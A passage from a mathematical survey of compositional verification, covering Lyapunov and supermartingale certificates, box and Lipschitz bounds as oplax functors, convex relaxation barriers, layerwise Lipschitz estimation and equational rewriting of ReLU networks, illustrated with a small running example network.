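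| x₂′ = −2x₂ + m | x₁²/2 | m²/6 (tightest) | r/3 | Yes |
| x₂′ = −2x₂ + 2m | x₁²/2 | 2m²/3 (tightest) | 4r/3 | No |
| x₂′ = −2x₂ + 2m | x₁² | 2m²/3 (tightest) | 2r/3 | Yes |

The method is sound, but a failed proof may mean only that the energies are badly scaled. A successful proof can also give loose bounds. With the doubled energy and α₁(a) = a², the certificate in the second row is φ′ + φ/2 ≤ a², where φ = x₁² + x₂²/2. If |a| never exceeds 1, the certificate guarantees that φ eventually falls to about 2 or less, which limits |x₂| to about 2, but |x₂| eventually falls to about 0.25 or less.

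Rescaling always works for linear cascades like this one, because enlarging an earlier component's energy does not affect the later one's assumptions. It can fail for a loop, such as x₁′ = −2x₁ + 1.8x₂ and x₂′ = −2x₂ + 1.8x₁. This system is stable, since x₁ + x₂ shrinks like e^(−0.2t) and x₁ − x₂ shrinks faster. But with equal quadratic energies and the tightest assumptions, the slack is 1.08r and the proof fails. Rescaling doesn't help, because enlarging one energy reduces the slack needed for one connection and increases it for the other. Changing the shape of the energies to x₁⁴/4 and x₂⁴/4 lowers the slack to about 0.83r, and the proof succeeds.

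Capucci and Myers do not treat neural networks here either, but a feed-forward network can again be part of the wiring. Let x′ = −2x + M(x), where M is a network with |M(x)| ≤ L|x| for every x. The process assumes c²/6 for a command c and guarantees x²/2, so the slack is L²r/3. The proof succeeds for L below √3 (about 1.73), although the loop is stable for every L below 2. The running example N(x) = |x| has L = 1, so it needs slack r/3. To use this rule, a verifier has to prove only the bound on M, without considering how the process evolves.

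### Lyapunov theory in other categories

A separate line of work studies which features of a system Lyapunov's theorem needs. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) treats a Lyapunov function V as a map from a system to the simplest stable system, y′ = 0 on the non-negative numbers. The map has to respect the dynamics only up to an inequality, V′ ≤ 0.

The axioms, called a setting for stability, require an object that represents time, a space of states, an ordered object of measurements and a distance between states. The distance must be non-negative and zero only between equal states, but need not satisfy the triangle inequality. In any such setting, a Lyapunov function proves that an equilibrium is stable. Kalman filtering, a method for estimating the state of a noisy system, is one of the less obvious examples.

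The converse holds if the measurements have suitable least upper bounds. One can then define V(x) as the greatest distance from the equilibrium that a run starting at x ever reaches. For example, the map (a, b) ↦ (2b, a/4) halves both coordinates every two steps. Starting from (0, 1), the distance from the origin is 1, 2, 0.5 and then 1. This distance sometimes increases, so it is not a Lyapunov function. At the same points, V is 2, 2, 1 and 1, and it never increases. However, this construction requires knowing the whole future of each run, which Lyapunov's method is meant to avoid.

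The sequel, *Categorical Lyapunov Stability II* (Ames, Mattenet and Moeller, 2025), applies the test directly to the system's equations. It describes a system as a map from each state to a possible change, such as a velocity or a next state, and proves that a condition on this map implies that V never increases along a run. The framework can represent a directed graph as a system, but a run can leave a node only if that node has exactly one outgoing edge, so the framework does not cover nondeterministic choice.

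*Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) goes further by basing stability on families of neighbourhoods of the equilibrium. Numerical Lyapunov functions are one way to obtain these families. These theories extend Lyapunov's theorem to new kinds of system, but they analyse one complete system at a time. Capucci and Myers's theory covers a narrower range of systems but adds the wiring of open components.

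### Certificates that are neural networks

None of this categorical work finds an energy function for a complicated system. An older numerical method searches for polynomials that are sums of squares, but it applies to polynomial dynamics and becomes too expensive in high dimensions. Since about 2018, researchers in control have trained neural networks to serve as certificates, often together with the controller. They do not use category theory. Three kinds are common:

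- A neural Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down.
- A neural barrier function separates the initial states from the unsafe ones by a boundary that no run can cross.
- A neural supermartingale decreases on average, so it can certify systems with random disturbances.

Training alone cannot prove that a certificate's conditions hold, because it tests them only at sampled states. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a controller and a certificate. The verifier either proves the conditions for all relevant states or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its training data. The loop ends with a proof or a timeout.

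A simple verifier divides the state space into a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant L to cover the states between grid points. For a required precision c, the grid has about (L/c)^d points in d dimensions. With L/c = 100 and six dimensions, that is 10¹² points, while covering a single run of comparable length takes about 100 points.

Henzinger and colleagues use this difference by checking the certificate while the system runs. Their monitor observes the state at regular intervals, computes a region that contains every state the system could reach soon, and verifies the certificate only there. Suppose a vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. Each check must then cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. If it does, a warning comes early enough for a backup controller to act. The method needs no access to the controller, but it gives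 no guarantee before deployment that the system will finish its task.

ReLU networks allow a more exact check because they are linear on each of finitely many regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for no run to leave the set where a network h is non-negative. The condition is that, in each linear region that contains part of the set's boundary, the velocity at the boundary does not point toward lower values of h.

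For example, h(x, y) = 1 − N(x) − N(y), where N is again the absolute value, is non-negative on a diamond. On the side where x and y are both positive, the condition is x′ + y′ ≤ 0. The other three sides give similar inequalities, and at each corner two of them apply. The system x′ = −x + y/2, y′ = −y satisfies all four inequalities, so a trajectory that starts in the diamond never leaves it.

Some earlier verifiers treated ReLU's derivative as a step function, which is not rigorous at the corners. An earlier exact method avoided that assumption but had to examine combinations of regions, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of regions on the boundary. Ren and colleagues visit the boundary regions one by one and pass each condition to a solver. They describe their method as the first that can also prove a ReLU barrier certificate wrong. This matters for the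 learning loop because an inconclusive answer leaves it unclear whether the learner should change the certificate.

### One neural certificate for each subsystem

Training a single certificate for a large network of machines is difficult because the state has many dimensions. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu et al., 2023) trains one ISS Lyapunov function Vᵢ and one controller for each subsystem. Whenever Vᵢ is at least χ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j, Vᵢ must shrink at a fixed relative rate. The function χ may differ between neighbours, but χ(r) must be smaller than r for every r > 0. If every subsystem meets this condition, the whole network is stable.

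This is called a small-gain condition because it holds when the subsystems influence each other only weakly. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) also builds neural Lyapunov functions from small-gain theory, but adds up the neighbours' influences.

In the loop with the coefficient 1.8, quadratic energies were not enough for the slack rule, which adds energies. They do satisfy the condition of Zhang and colleagues, which compares them, with χ(r) = 0.9r. If x₂² ≥ 0.9x₁², then |x₁| ≤ 1.055|x₂|, so the derivative of x₂²/2 is at most (−2 + 1.8 · 1.055)x₂², or about −0.1x₂². The same calculation works with the two components exchanged. The slack rule keeps a single total for the whole system, which makes diagrams easy to nest but does not record which component has the larger energy.

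The condition involves only a subsystem and its neighbours, so certificates can be reused in larger networks. In a platoon of trucks, each truck reacts to the ones directly ahead and behind. If the three middle trucks in a platoon of five share a controller and a certificate, every middle truck in a longer platoon can use them. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to networks of up to 100 subsystems and report tracking errors up to 75% lower than with reinforcement learning. However, they train with a loss built from the stability conditions, and a low loss on sampled states does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere.

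### Learned policies with probability bounds

With random disturbances, a controller may be able to guarantee success only with some probability. A reach-avoid task asks it to reach a target region without entering an unsafe one. A supermartingale certificate for such a task is a non-negative function V with three further properties:

1. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
2. V is at least λ at every unsafe state, for some λ > 1.
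3. Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value falls at each step.

A gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse reaches 100 coins with probability at most 1/100. By a similar argument, V reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ, so the controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) improved this bound to 1 − γᴺ/λ, where γ < 1 is the factor by which V shrinks on average at each step and N is a lower limit on the number of steps needed to reach an unsafe state. The limit exists because V can rise only by a bounded amount per step. If λ = 100, γ = 0.99 and V can rise by at most 0.5 per step, then N = 198, and the bound improves from 0.99 to about 0.9986.

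The improvement matters because probabilities multiply when policies run in sequence. The CLAPS algorithm represents a task as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. It learns a policy and a certificate for each edge it needs, multiplies the probability bounds along each path, and keeps the path with the highest product. One policy's target region is the next policy's initial region, so it plays the same role as the middle condition in Hoare's sequencing rule. The product is valid because each bound holds from every state in the policy's initial region.

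They tested CLAPS on a simulated agent that has to cross nine rooms despite random noise. A single policy for the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the verifier could not prove any bound for it. Splitting the task produced a verified path with three policies. The bounds on individual edges were modest:

| From | To | Proven probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Room (0, 0) | Room (1, 0) | 75.1% |
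| Room (1, 0) | Room (2, 0) | 71.4% |
| Room (0, 0) | Room (2, 0), directly | 57.7% |

Going through room (1, 0) gives a combined bound of 53.6%, so the direct policy is better even though its task is longer. Splitting a task makes each proof easier, but every additional part multiplies the bound by another number below one. Some edges could not be verified within the four-hour limit, including one needed for the simplest route.

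*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) is a later method that reuses such certificates after part of the environment changes. In its example, a robot moves through a warehouse with nine rooms, and one of the robot's policies has a proven success probability of 0.88. That proof requires V to be at least 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, at unsafe states. An obstacle then appears in a room that this policy rarely visits. If v is the lowest value of V in that room, the new guarantee is the smaller of 0.88 and 1 − 1/v. In the example it is 0.70, which corresponds to a v of about 3.3.

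This guarantee holds whatever now happens in the affected room. Lutz and colleagues prove that it is the best one the old certificate can give without further information, and that the certificate can give none if v is below 1. Recalculating the bound took about a thousandth as much computation as certifying the policy again. For a chain of policies, the method also identifies those the change affects, so that a planner can route the robot through the others.

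Research on these certificates continued in 2026 with *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, on decision processes whose probabilities depend on parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. Capucci and Myers plan to use supermartingales in an extension to whole runs. This would let certified wiring diagrams, including those with feedback, join components whose certificates are neural supermartingales. CLAPS joins policies only in sequence or as alternatives.

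## Why bounds get looser where components join

The slack in the previous section measures what a stability proof loses at the connections between components. Bounds on feed-forward networks have a similar loss. A verifier can bound every layer as tightly as its method allows and still get a loose bound for the network, because it loses information between the layers.

### Boxes in place of sets

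Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, analyses programs with simplified descriptions of sets instead of the sets themselves. For a neural network, the simplest descriptions are boxes, which give each neuron a range and record nothing else. Two maps connect sets and boxes:

- α takes a set of points to the smallest box that contains it.
- γ takes a box to the set of all points in it.

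A box B contains a set S exactly when it contains the smallest box around S. In symbols, α(S) ≤ B exactly when S ⊆ γ(B), where ≤ means that one box lies inside another. A pair of maps with this property is a Galois connection. It follows that S ⊆ γ(α(S)), so replacing a set with its box can add points but never removes any.

The map Box(f) = α∘f∘γ takes all the points in a box (γ), applies f to them, and encloses the results in the smallest possible box (α). No sound map on boxes is more precise, so researchers call it the best abstract transformer of f.

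The range of a layer's outputs is easy to compute from the ranges of its inputs. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and every input with a negative weight is at its highest. It is highest when these are reversed. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. Doing this for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

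For the network N on [−1, 1], this calculation gives the loose range [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. The map α expands the L-shaped set of the first layer's actual outputs to a square, which adds the impossible corner (u, v) = (1, 1). Both layer maps are already the best possible, so analyzing either layer more carefully would not tighten the range.

The effect also occurs in ordinary programs. *A Categorical Framework for Program Semantics and Semantic Abstraction* (Katsumata, Rival and Dubut, 2023) describes a program that replaces an integer x with 4x − 2 and then takes the absolute value. If x is 0 or 1, the first step gives −2 or 2, so the output is always 2. Interval analysis gets [−2, 2] after the first step and [0, 2] at the end.

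Such losses can build up with depth. Suppose each of eight layers rotates the plane by 45 degrees, so that together they return every point to where it started. The smallest axis-aligned box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so drawing a new box after each layer gives a final box that is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide.

### Best abstractions form an oplax functor

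Box sends each space to its collection of boxes and each function to a map between such collections. It is not a functor, because Box(g∘f) takes [−1, 1] to [0, 1] for the two layers of N, while Box(g)∘Box(f) takes it to [0, 2]. It is an oplax functor, which preserves composition only up to an inequality:

Box(g∘f) ≤ Box(g)∘Box(f).

Katsumata and colleagues prove this for any Galois connection, not just the one between sets and boxes. They credit Steffen, Jay and Mendler with the first use of oplax functors for program analysis, in 1992. The proof is one line:

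α∘g∘f∘γ ≤ α∘g∘(γ∘α)∘f∘γ.

Box(g)∘Box(f) differs from Box(g∘f) only by an extra γ∘α between f and g, which can enlarge a set but not shrink it. Since g and α preserve inclusion, the result of Box(g)∘Box(f) is always at least as large as that of Box(g∘f). A similar inequality holds for the identity function, and for boxes it is an equality.

The inequality guarantees that bounds for separate layers can be chained soundly at any depth. It also shows where precision is lost, since γ∘α is the only difference between the two sides. But it gives no estimate of the loss and no way to reduce it, so a verifier that uses boxes still gets [0, 2] for N.

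*Abstract Compilation as Abstraction of Operator Semantics, applied to Cost Analysis* (Rustenholz, Mansutti and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result to bound the running time of programs. It associates soundness with oplax functors and completeness with lax functors, for which the inequality points the other way.

A verifier that works layer by layer defines its map for the network as the composite of its maps for the layers, rather than computing Box(g∘f). This map therefore preserves composition exactly, but that does not show that it is precise. Katsumata and colleagues similarly prove that, for a small programming language with loops, an analysis built up from the parts of a program is a true functor and is never more precise than the best abstraction.

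Some analyses are not even oplax. For example, an analysis might return no information about any program that changes more than one variable. It would handle "x = 0" and "y = 1" perfectly on their own but return no information about the two in sequence. Katsumata and colleagues call this example very contrived, but a time limit has the same effect. A verifier may find useful bounds for each half of a deep network and run out of time on the whole.

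### When joining costs nothing

Let S be the set of outputs that f produces from a given box. The two sides of the inequality agree on that box exactly when the points that γ∘α adds to S do not enlarge the smallest box around the outputs of g. Katsumata and colleagues' notion of a complete abstraction yields two sufficient conditions:

- S is already a box, so γ∘α adds nothing. This holds when f applies ReLU to each coordinate of a box.
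- For every set S, the outputs of g on S and on γ(α(S)) have the same smallest box. This holds when g applies ReLU to each coordinate, because ReLU never decreases and the ends of each range determine the result.

Because of the second condition, a box analysis loses precision only where one layer's outputs enter the next layer's weighted sums, not between a layer's weighted sums and its activation function.

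Equality can also hold by coincidence. If the second layer of N computed u − v instead of u + v, its outputs would fill [−1, 1] on both the L and the square. The analysis would still add the same impossible points, but its final bound would be exact. Boxes never lose precision on monotone networks of any depth, because each layer's outputs include the lowest and highest corners of the box around them.

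The bound also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a verifier tracks ranges for u + v and u − v instead of u and v, the bound for N is exact, because u + v lies in [0, 1] on the L. Changing coordinates is one way to get the better middle statements recommended earlier.

Kincaid and Zhu (2026), in *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis*, study how such changes affect an analysis. In their categories, the objects are whole programs and the arrows are relationships between programs, such as a renaming of variables. An analysis is robust if it is a functor from programs to results, so that related programs get related results. They recount an example in which a common method finds both limits of a loop that counts from 1 to 5, but finds only the upper limit when the program also keeps a running total in a second variable. Rice's theorem rules out an analysis that treats all equivalent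 programs alike, so Kincaid and Zhu show how to design analyses that respect particular relationships, including linear changes of variables.

The order in which an analysis joins three parts can affect the result. Rustenholz and colleagues compose functions that take a number to an interval. In their example, f sends every number to [−1, 1], g sends negative numbers to −1 and all others to 1, and h squares its input. Joining f and g first gives [−1, 1], and squaring that gives [0, 1]. Joining g and h first gives a function that always returns 1, so the final result is exactly 1. They prove that, for intervals, joining the later functions first is never less precise.

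Treating larger pieces as single units avoids more of the loss but takes more computation. In preliminary experiments, Rustenholz and colleagues could directly compute the best abstraction of small whole programs, but the method scaled poorly. They suggest medium-sized pieces as a compromise.

### Lipschitz constants depend on where one cuts

The Lipschitz constant also defines an oplax functor. Its target is a category with one object, whose arrows are the non-negative numbers, composed by multiplication. Write Lip(f) for the smallest Lipschitz constant of f. The identity has constant 1, and the product rule for layers supplies the inequality:

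Lip(g∘f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f).

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this inequality and similar ones for adding functions and for stacking their outputs. Equality holds only if f sends the pairs of points it stretches most to pairs that g also stretches most.

In N, they do not. Split N into the linear map A(x) = (x, −x), the ReLUs and the final sum. A stretches distances by √2 along the direction (1, −1), and the sum sends that direction to zero. The sum stretches most along (1, 1), a direction that A never produces. The bound depends on the cuts:

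| Pieces | Their constants | Bound for N |
|---|---|---|
| A; ReLU; sum | √2, 1, √2 | 2 |
| A; ReLU and sum together | √2, √2 | 2 |
| A and ReLU together; sum | 1, √2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| N as one piece | 1 | 1 |

Joining A to the ReLUs helps because, for any x, the ReLUs set one of the two coordinates to zero. Joining the ReLUs to the sum also leaves two pieces but does not help.

A cut that doesn't loosen box bounds can therefore loosen Lipschitz bounds, and vice versa. Each of the eight rotations has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of their constants is exact, while the box grows sixteenfold.

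Multiplication also magnifies any error in the individual constants. Earlier papers used a constant of 1 for both the sigmoid activation function and softmax, which Luo and colleagues correct to ¼ and ½ respectively. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of ¼ makes the bound about a million times too large.

One remedy is to combine several ways of cutting. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, use the fact that ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. A network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ is then half a linear network and half a network with absolute values in place of ReLUs. With ‖W‖ for the largest singular value of W, this gives the bound

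½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

N has W₂W₁ = 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, so the bound is ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, which is the true value.

For deeper networks, the formula averages over all ways of grouping consecutive matrices, and the number of groupings doubles with each layer. Combettes and Pesquet tested it on 1,000 random networks with three layers of 10, 6 and 3 neurons, where its bound averaged 67% of the plain product. A sharper bound, the maximum over all on-off patterns of the hidden neurons, averaged 45%, but 16 hidden neurons already have 65,536 patterns. Combettes and Pesquet also prove that if no weight is negative, ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ is itself a valid Lipschitz bound, so one can multiply the matrices before taking the norm and avoid the cuts.

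### Constraints on several neurons at once

Boxes lose the relationships between neurons, so many verifiers use linear inequalities instead. A convex relaxation replaces each ReLU with inequalities that its input and output satisfy, and linear programming then finds the bounds. For an input z in [−1, 1] and an output r, the triangle relaxation uses

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ ½(z + 1).

For N, this gives u ≤ ½(x + 1) and v ≤ ½(1 − x). Adding the two gives u + v ≤ 1, so the bound is exact. Each ReLU has its own inequalities, but both sets contain x, which is enough to exclude the point (1, 1).

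The method is no longer enough for two inputs. The larger of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the triangle relaxation bounds this above by ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, note that relaxations that treat each neuron separately cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes this function.

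A multi-neuron relaxation also allows inequalities that involve several neurons. Here the inequality r ≤ 1 − x₂, where r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives the exact bound x₂ + r ≤ 1. Repeating the step gives exact bounds for the largest of any number of inputs.

Mao and colleagues asked whether such relaxations can be exact for every network if cost is no object. They considered the most precise convex method that works one layer at a time and proved that it cannot. A variant of N shows why. Keep the first layer and let the rest of the network compute

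K = |u − ½| + |v − ½|.

On the L, at least one of u and v is zero, so K is at least ½. But any convex set that contains the L also contains (½, ½), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the formula gives 0 at that midpoint. So no convex method that works layer by layer can prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 widens the gap from ½ to 500. Mao and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large for any input region that is a convex polytope.

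Wherever the network is cut in two, the method's bounds are no tighter than those from replacing the first part's outputs with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The bounds therefore loosen where the parts join, as they did with boxes.

Analysing several layers together does not remove the limit. Even if a method analyses any 99% of consecutive layers as one unit, inserting enough layers that leave their input unchanged between the two halves of a network keeps the method from relating one half to the other. Only a method that analyses all the layers at once is exact for every network. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. They extend it to sigmoid and other common activation functions and have formalised their proofs in Lean.

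One of two ways around the barrier is to rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which the best layerwise method is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so that range must be known in advance. Still, the result shows that the barrier depends on how a network represents a function rather than on the function itself.

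The practical way to tighten the bound is to split the inputs. Splitting [−1, 1] at zero cuts the L into two line segments, which are already convex, and the exact bound K ≥ ½ follows on each half. Branch-and-bound verifiers make such splits automatically. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues consider, a verifier with the best layerwise relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than one that treats neurons separately, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes longer to solve, so the total time may not be shorter.

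### Layers that never stretch distances

Instead of improving the analysis, one can choose an architecture that makes the simple analysis useful, such as a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers. A classifier's decision is then certain not to change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / √2.

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6, for example, the distance is about 0.99. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

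*Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes three ways to keep a layer 1-Lipschitz:

- A penalty during training pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves distances. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so it does not strictly guarantee the constant.
- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into a suitable matrix. Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value is a simple example.
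- The optimiser itself moves only among orthogonal matrices.

These constraints can lower the bound, but they can also limit which functions the network can compute. Dividing both weight matrices of N by their largest singular value, √2, satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes ½|x|. This is the largest multiple of |x| that any two-layer ReLU network with weight matrices of norm at most 1 can compute. A hidden neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a can change the slope by at most |aw|, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these changes total at most 1. The slope of c|x| changes by 2c at zero, so c cannot exceed ½.

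The constrained network also gives no better guarantee. The program labels x "large" when N(x) > 0.5, so with the output halved, the threshold becomes 0.25. At x = 0.8 the output is 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.15, the same radius the product bound of 2 gave for the original N.

A different kind of layer avoids the problem. The survey lists one that computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b)

and is 1-Lipschitz for every non-zero θ. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. Reversing the sign gives N with its true constant. The layer adds its input to the result of the ReLU step, and the survey reports that this feature has improved performance in experiments.

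Certificates can be small even when the constant is known, because ordinary training can leave the two highest scores almost equal. Designers therefore use loss functions that reward a wide gap between those scores. They measure success by the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius, because a certificate shows only that a decision is stable, and a wrong decision can be stable too.

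Attention, the central component of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of the input together. The product rule therefore gives no bound for a standard transformer. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements for attention, but according to the survey, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

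### One small problem per layer

A verifier can also leave the trained network unchanged and pass more than a single number from layer to layer. LipSDP, a method from 2019, assigns a positive multiplier to each hidden neuron and combines the multipliers and weights in one matrix. If the matrix is positive definite, it certifies a Lipschitz bound. These bounds are much tighter than the product of the layers' bounds, but the matrix grows with the size of the whole network.

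Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split this test into one small test per layer. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i and Λᵢ the diagonal matrix of its multipliers. Starting from the identity matrix M₀, they compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

The large matrix passes its test exactly when every Mᵢ is positive definite and the last one satisfies a similar condition involving the bound. For given multipliers, splitting the test therefore doesn't loosen the bound. Each layer passes on a matrix that records how much the network so far can stretch each direction, whereas the product rule keeps only the largest stretch.

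Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can still loosen the bound, since the best choice for one layer may not be the best for the network. ECLipsE chooses them by solving a small optimisation problem that includes the next layer's weights. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula that does not include the next layer.

ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE give different bounds for N. If both hidden neurons have the multiplier λ, which must lie between 0 and 2, then M₁ has eigenvalue λ in the direction (1, 1) and λ − λ²/2 in the direction (1, −1). The second layer responds only to (1, 1), so the bound is √(2/λ). ECLipsE-Fast maximizes the smaller eigenvalue, which gives λ = 1 and the bound √2. ECLipsE takes the second layer into account and moves λ towards 2, so its bound approaches the true value, 1.

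The cost for a network with n hidden layers of m neurons grows as follows:

| Method | Growth of the cost | Bound for N |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | n⁴m⁴ | 1 |
| ECLipsE | nm⁴ | 1 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | nm³ | √2 |

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random networks with up to 100 layers. With 80 neurons per layer, the two versions of LipSDP failed to finish within 15 minutes at 30 and 50 layers. The running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew linearly with depth. Where LipSDP finished, their bounds were very close to LipSDP's, and ECLipsE-Fast was thousands of times faster than the corresponding version of LipSDP.

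ECLipsE has more trouble with wide layers. On 50-layer networks, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once each layer had 300 neurons, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer.

LipSDP can also handle deep networks by splitting them into blocks and multiplying the blocks' Lipschitz constants. Under a time limit, this analysis is not oplax, because analysing the blocks gives a finite bound and analysing the whole network gives none. But multiplying the constants makes the bound looser again where the blocks join. On networks with 100 layers, ECLipsE-Fast was faster and gave tighter bounds than the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per layer, whatever the block size.

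Most of this evidence comes from networks with random weights, which may behave differently from trained ones. The trained examples were four small handwritten-digit classifiers, each with three layers and at least 97% accuracy. All the methods gave similar bounds on these, so ECLipsE's main advantage was speed. Xu and Sivaranjani leave methods tailored to convolutional and residual networks to future work.

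## Equations between networks, and architectures built to obey them

Two networks that compute the same function can have bounds of different tightness, so a proof that fails for one may succeed for the other. Using the second network in place of the first requires a proof that they are equal. An equation such as N(−x) = N(x) can also itself be a guarantee, and some architectures satisfy such an equation for any weights.

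### Replacing a part with an equal part

A string diagram shows each component as a box, with input wires on the left and output wires on the right. Joining wires composes boxes in sequence, and stacking boxes composes them in parallel. The interchange law needs no separate proof in this notation because both sides are the same picture, two rows of two boxes.

If two parts c and d compute the same function, replacing c with d in a diagram leaves the function of the whole diagram unchanged, because the translation from diagrams to functions preserves both kinds of composition. Equations therefore stay exact when parts are combined, whereas box bounds and Lipschitz constants can become looser. The replacement can still change training, because software can compute different derivatives at a kink for two diagrams of the same function.

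For example, the equation ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 gives a proof by rewriting that N(x) = |x|:

1. By definition, N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
2. Replacing both ReLUs gives (x + |x|)/2 + (−x + |−x|)/2.
3. The terms x and −x cancel, which leaves (|x| + |−x|)/2.
4. Since |−x| = |x|, this equals |x|.

The proof handles positive and negative x together in its last step, which holds because |x| is the larger of x and −x, regardless of the order in which they are listed.

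*Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (Boisseau and Piedeleu, 2021) gives a complete set of rules for such proofs. Its diagrams describe relations instead of functions, so a diagram with one wire on each side stands for a set of pairs (x, y). The basic boxes copy a value, add two values, multiply by a constant, supply the number 1, or require one value to be at least as large as another. Diagrams built from these boxes describe polyhedra, the sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Finite unions of such diagrams describe piecewise-linear relations. One example is the L-shaped set of pairs (u, v) that pass between the two layers of N. Its mirror image describes an ideal diode, which allows either a current or a voltage difference but not both.

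Boisseau and Piedeleu extend the known rules for polyhedra with one axiom, that every number is at least zero or at most zero. They prove that the resulting rules are complete, meaning that whenever one piecewise-linear relation contains another, the containment follows from the axioms. They also show that the language can express every ReLU network. They apply the language to electronic circuits and leave neural networks to future work.

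The theorem covers containment as well as equality, so it applies to the verification problem. The claim that N(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1] means that the pairs (x, N(x)) with x in that interval lie in the half-plane y ≤ 1, so a proof from the axioms exists. The same holds for any ReLU network if finitely many linear constraints define P and Q.

Such proofs can be very long. Boisseau and Piedeleu note that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of diodes in a circuit, much as the number of on-off patterns in a network grows with the number of ReLUs. Because verification is coNP-hard, any calculus whose proofs are quick to check must lack short proofs of some true properties, unless NP = coNP.

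### A logic for ReLU networks

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) shows which rewriting steps are enough to turn any ReLU network into any other that computes the same function.

For tanh networks, changes within single layers, such as reordering neurons or flipping signs, are enough to turn one network into another that computes the same function. They are not enough for ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) compute the same function, but the first has two hidden layers and the second has one, so changes within single layers cannot turn one into the other.

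Łukasiewicz logic supplies the missing steps. Its truth values are the numbers from 0 to 1, and its operations are:

- "or": x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- "and": x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- "not": ¬x = 1 − x

These agree with the usual Boolean operations on the values 0 and 1. On the whole interval, the formulas express exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions with integer coefficients and values between 0 and 1.

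The running example becomes such a formula if we write x = 2t − 1, so that t runs from 0 to 1 as x runs from −1 to 1. Then N(x) = |2t − 1|, which is

(t ⊙ t) ⊕ (¬t ⊙ ¬t).

In Boolean logic this formula would mean "t or not t" and always be true, but here it equals 0 at t = ½. We can now prove the symmetry of N in two steps. Changing the sign of x replaces t with ¬t, which gives (¬t ⊙ ¬t) ⊕ (¬¬t ⊙ ¬¬t). The axioms ¬¬t = t and a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a turn this back into the original formula.

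Zhang and Bölcskei extract a formula from each network while keeping a record of its layers, rewrite the formula using the axioms, and build a network from the result. Chang had already proved that the axioms are enough to rewrite any formula as any other with the same values, so two networks compute the same function on the unit cube exactly when one network's formula can be rewritten as the other's. The basic theorem requires integer weights and biases, outputs between 0 and 1, and a mild condition that excludes degenerate networks. Additional axioms for scaling extend it to rational and real weights, and with real weights the theorem holds on any closed, bounded box.

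One of the axioms that rearrange several layers at once is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

Both sides of the axiom equal the larger of x and y, so the order of the inputs does not matter. The two sides correspond to different networks, y + ReLU(x − y) and x + ReLU(y − x).

The calculus can also simplify a network. In one example, the network computes

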